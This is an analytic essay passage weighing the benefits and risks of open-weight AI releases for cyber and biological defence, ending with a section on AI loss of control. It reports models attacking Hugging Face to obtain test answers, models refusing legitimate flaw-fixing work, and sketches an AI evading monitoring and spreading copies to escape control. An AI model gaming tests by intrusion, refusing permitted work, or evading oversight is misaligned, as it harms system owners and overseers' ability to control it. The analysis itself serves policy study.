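The offence–defence balance in cybersecurity depends partly on who can use the best tools. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights think wide access favours defenders, and history supports their view. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools because developers can test their own software more thoroughly than outsiders can, and can do so before selling it.

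Open weights also help defenders whom closed developers overlook. A small hospital is unlikely to get a place in Glasswing, but its security contractor can download GLM-5.3. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical flaws that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Such refusals will usually stop a law-abiding engineer, though a criminal may find a way around them.

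The counterargument is that defenders need a head start, which Glasswing gave them only because Anthropic kept the weights private. If Anthropic had published them in April, attackers would have received the model on the same day as Mozilla and would have needed only one flaw that Mozilla had not yet fixed. A model can also do much of the work of building an attack, which fuzzers leave to a person.

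Released weights may also help attackers more than defenders, because a vetted defender can often get a better closed model and a banned attacker can't. This argument is strong if vetting is quick and reaches small organisations, but weak if most defenders end up in the position Hugging Face faced in July.

A staged release could partly satisfy both sides, since small organisations would still get cheap tools once the worst flaws were fixed. But even if the release is well timed, the remaining flaws will mostly be in systems whose owners have no one to fix them.

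Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is already changing how fast people find and exploit software flaws. Learning whether attackers or defenders gain more would require other measurements. One is whether both sides find the same flaws. If they do, every repair removes a flaw that attackers could have used. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, say an AI tool found several flaws that a different researcher then found independently. Another measurement is whether repeated scans of the same software turn up fewer serious flaws each time. Investigators could also record which models attackers used in real break-ins, and whether those attackers could have used a closed model instead.

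### Why an attack may be faster than the defence in biology

Dario Amodei argues that in biology an attack may take far less time than the defence against it. A virus spreads by itself once it is released, but defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the virus, develop a vaccine or treatment, manufacture it and get it to millions of people. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines that December.

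Exponential growth makes each lost week expensive. If *N* people are infected now and the number doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is

N × 2^(t/d)

If 100 people were infected and the number doubled every five days, about 410,000 would be infected after 60 days. These figures are invented, and real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, but the example shows why Amodei's argument doesn't make defence hopeless. If masks and other measures slowed the doubling to every ten days, only 6,400 people would be infected after 60 days. If health workers caught the outbreak 20 days earlier, they would start with about six cases instead of 100.

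Defenders can prepare for a virus before they know which one is coming. Toner, who stresses that she isn't an expert in biosecurity, suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding systems that detect disease, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. She also wants factories that can switch quickly to making a new vaccine.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply to worries like Amodei's by pointing to the steps that come before an attack. Someone who has instructions from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and society can put obstacles at each of these points. The low success rates in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial lend this argument some support. These steps are also the natural place to intervene once models run on private machines because, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues, misuse can then no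 longer be detected through the model's provider.

The best-known obstacle is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI made screening a condition for DNA bought with federal research money. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and in May told officials to revise or replace the screening rules. Conditions on federal money don't cover private buyers, and a customer turned away by one company can try another that doesn't screen.

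The replies weaken Amodei's argument but don't refute it. Obstacles to obtaining materials stop beginners more effectively than they stop trained biologists, and screening works best on sequences already known to be dangerous. Most of the measures are also only partly in place. Toner described them as work still to be done, and Kapoor and Narayanan consider the US government's record on resilience poor.

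Open weights offer defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A vaccine laboratory may want to run a model on its own machines, but it can also register with a closed developer, and there are far fewer such laboratories than organisations with computers to protect. The benefit of a release is therefore modest, and the release could also help anyone attempting a biological attack, which nobody can stop with a software patch.

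Researchers would have to test attackers' capabilities and defences separately. They can't judge whether defences keep up by counting attacks, because there are hardly any and the first successful one might kill millions. Trials like Hong and colleagues' could measure how much current models help both beginners and experts in the laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to try to get past the safeguards on dangerous materials. Governments could also run drills to measure how many days pass between the first cases and detection, and between detection and the first doses.

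### Is a few months long enough?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months in hacking ability. An average flaw found through Glasswing takes two weeks to patch, and a typical organisation then needs 43 to 87 days to install the patch, so the whole process takes two to three and a half months. On these figures, the plan works for an ordinary flaw if defenders find it and start repairing it at once.

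Patching works best for software like Firefox, whose developer has engineers to write fixes and can send them to users automatically. It also works for cloud services, where the provider can update all its own machines.

Open-source projects with few maintainers are much less likely to finish patching in time. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and its weights came out at the end of August. About a week later, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws out of more than 26,000 suspected ones, according to Garrity. Many of the rest may be harmless or false alarms, but nobody had checked most of them.

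Typical repair times also don't show how slow the slowest organisations are. Verizon found that the organisations it studied had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Hospitals, schools and small government offices often have old equipment and few specialists, so a seven-month delay may do them little good unless someone also pays for the repairs. The delay could also end without warning, because, as Toner notes, a new technique might make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

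In biology, a few months is too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine, but long enough to buy masks or enforce existing screening rules. Defenders may also have had longer than that. Toner thought in 2025 that the warning about AI helping beginners make known pathogens was already clear enough to start work. More than a year has passed since, so lack of action explains more of the shortfall in defences than lack of time. No comparable estimate exists of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology, so it is hard to say how much time defenders have left.

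### What preparation offers against loss of control

Toner says the argument for using the interval does not cover AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience with criminals getting better tools, but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

Some of the same defences would still help against an AI acting on its own. Hugging Face thought it was fighting a human attacker's AI agent, but its response worked just as well on models acting on their own. It spotted the intruder, cancelled the stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines. Making networks harder to break into would also make them harder for an escaped AI to use, and screening DNA orders would hinder an AI trying to obtain a virus as much as it would a person.

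Bernardi and colleagues consider a slower loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem to make better ones. They suggest limiting automation where mistakes would be disastrous, requiring a person to approve certain decisions, protecting employees who report problems, and removing harmful AI systems from important roles. These measures have to be in place early, because a government that already depends on an AI system may not be able to switch it off.

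The models that attacked Hugging Face did so to get the answers to a test, and OpenAI found no sign of a wider aim. A more capable system trying to stay outside human control could study the defences, avoid the behaviour that monitoring is designed to detect, and wait until it had copies in many places. Ordinary preparation would make this harder even without a guardian AI, but it cannot be relied on to stop an opponent that understands the defences better than the people who built them.
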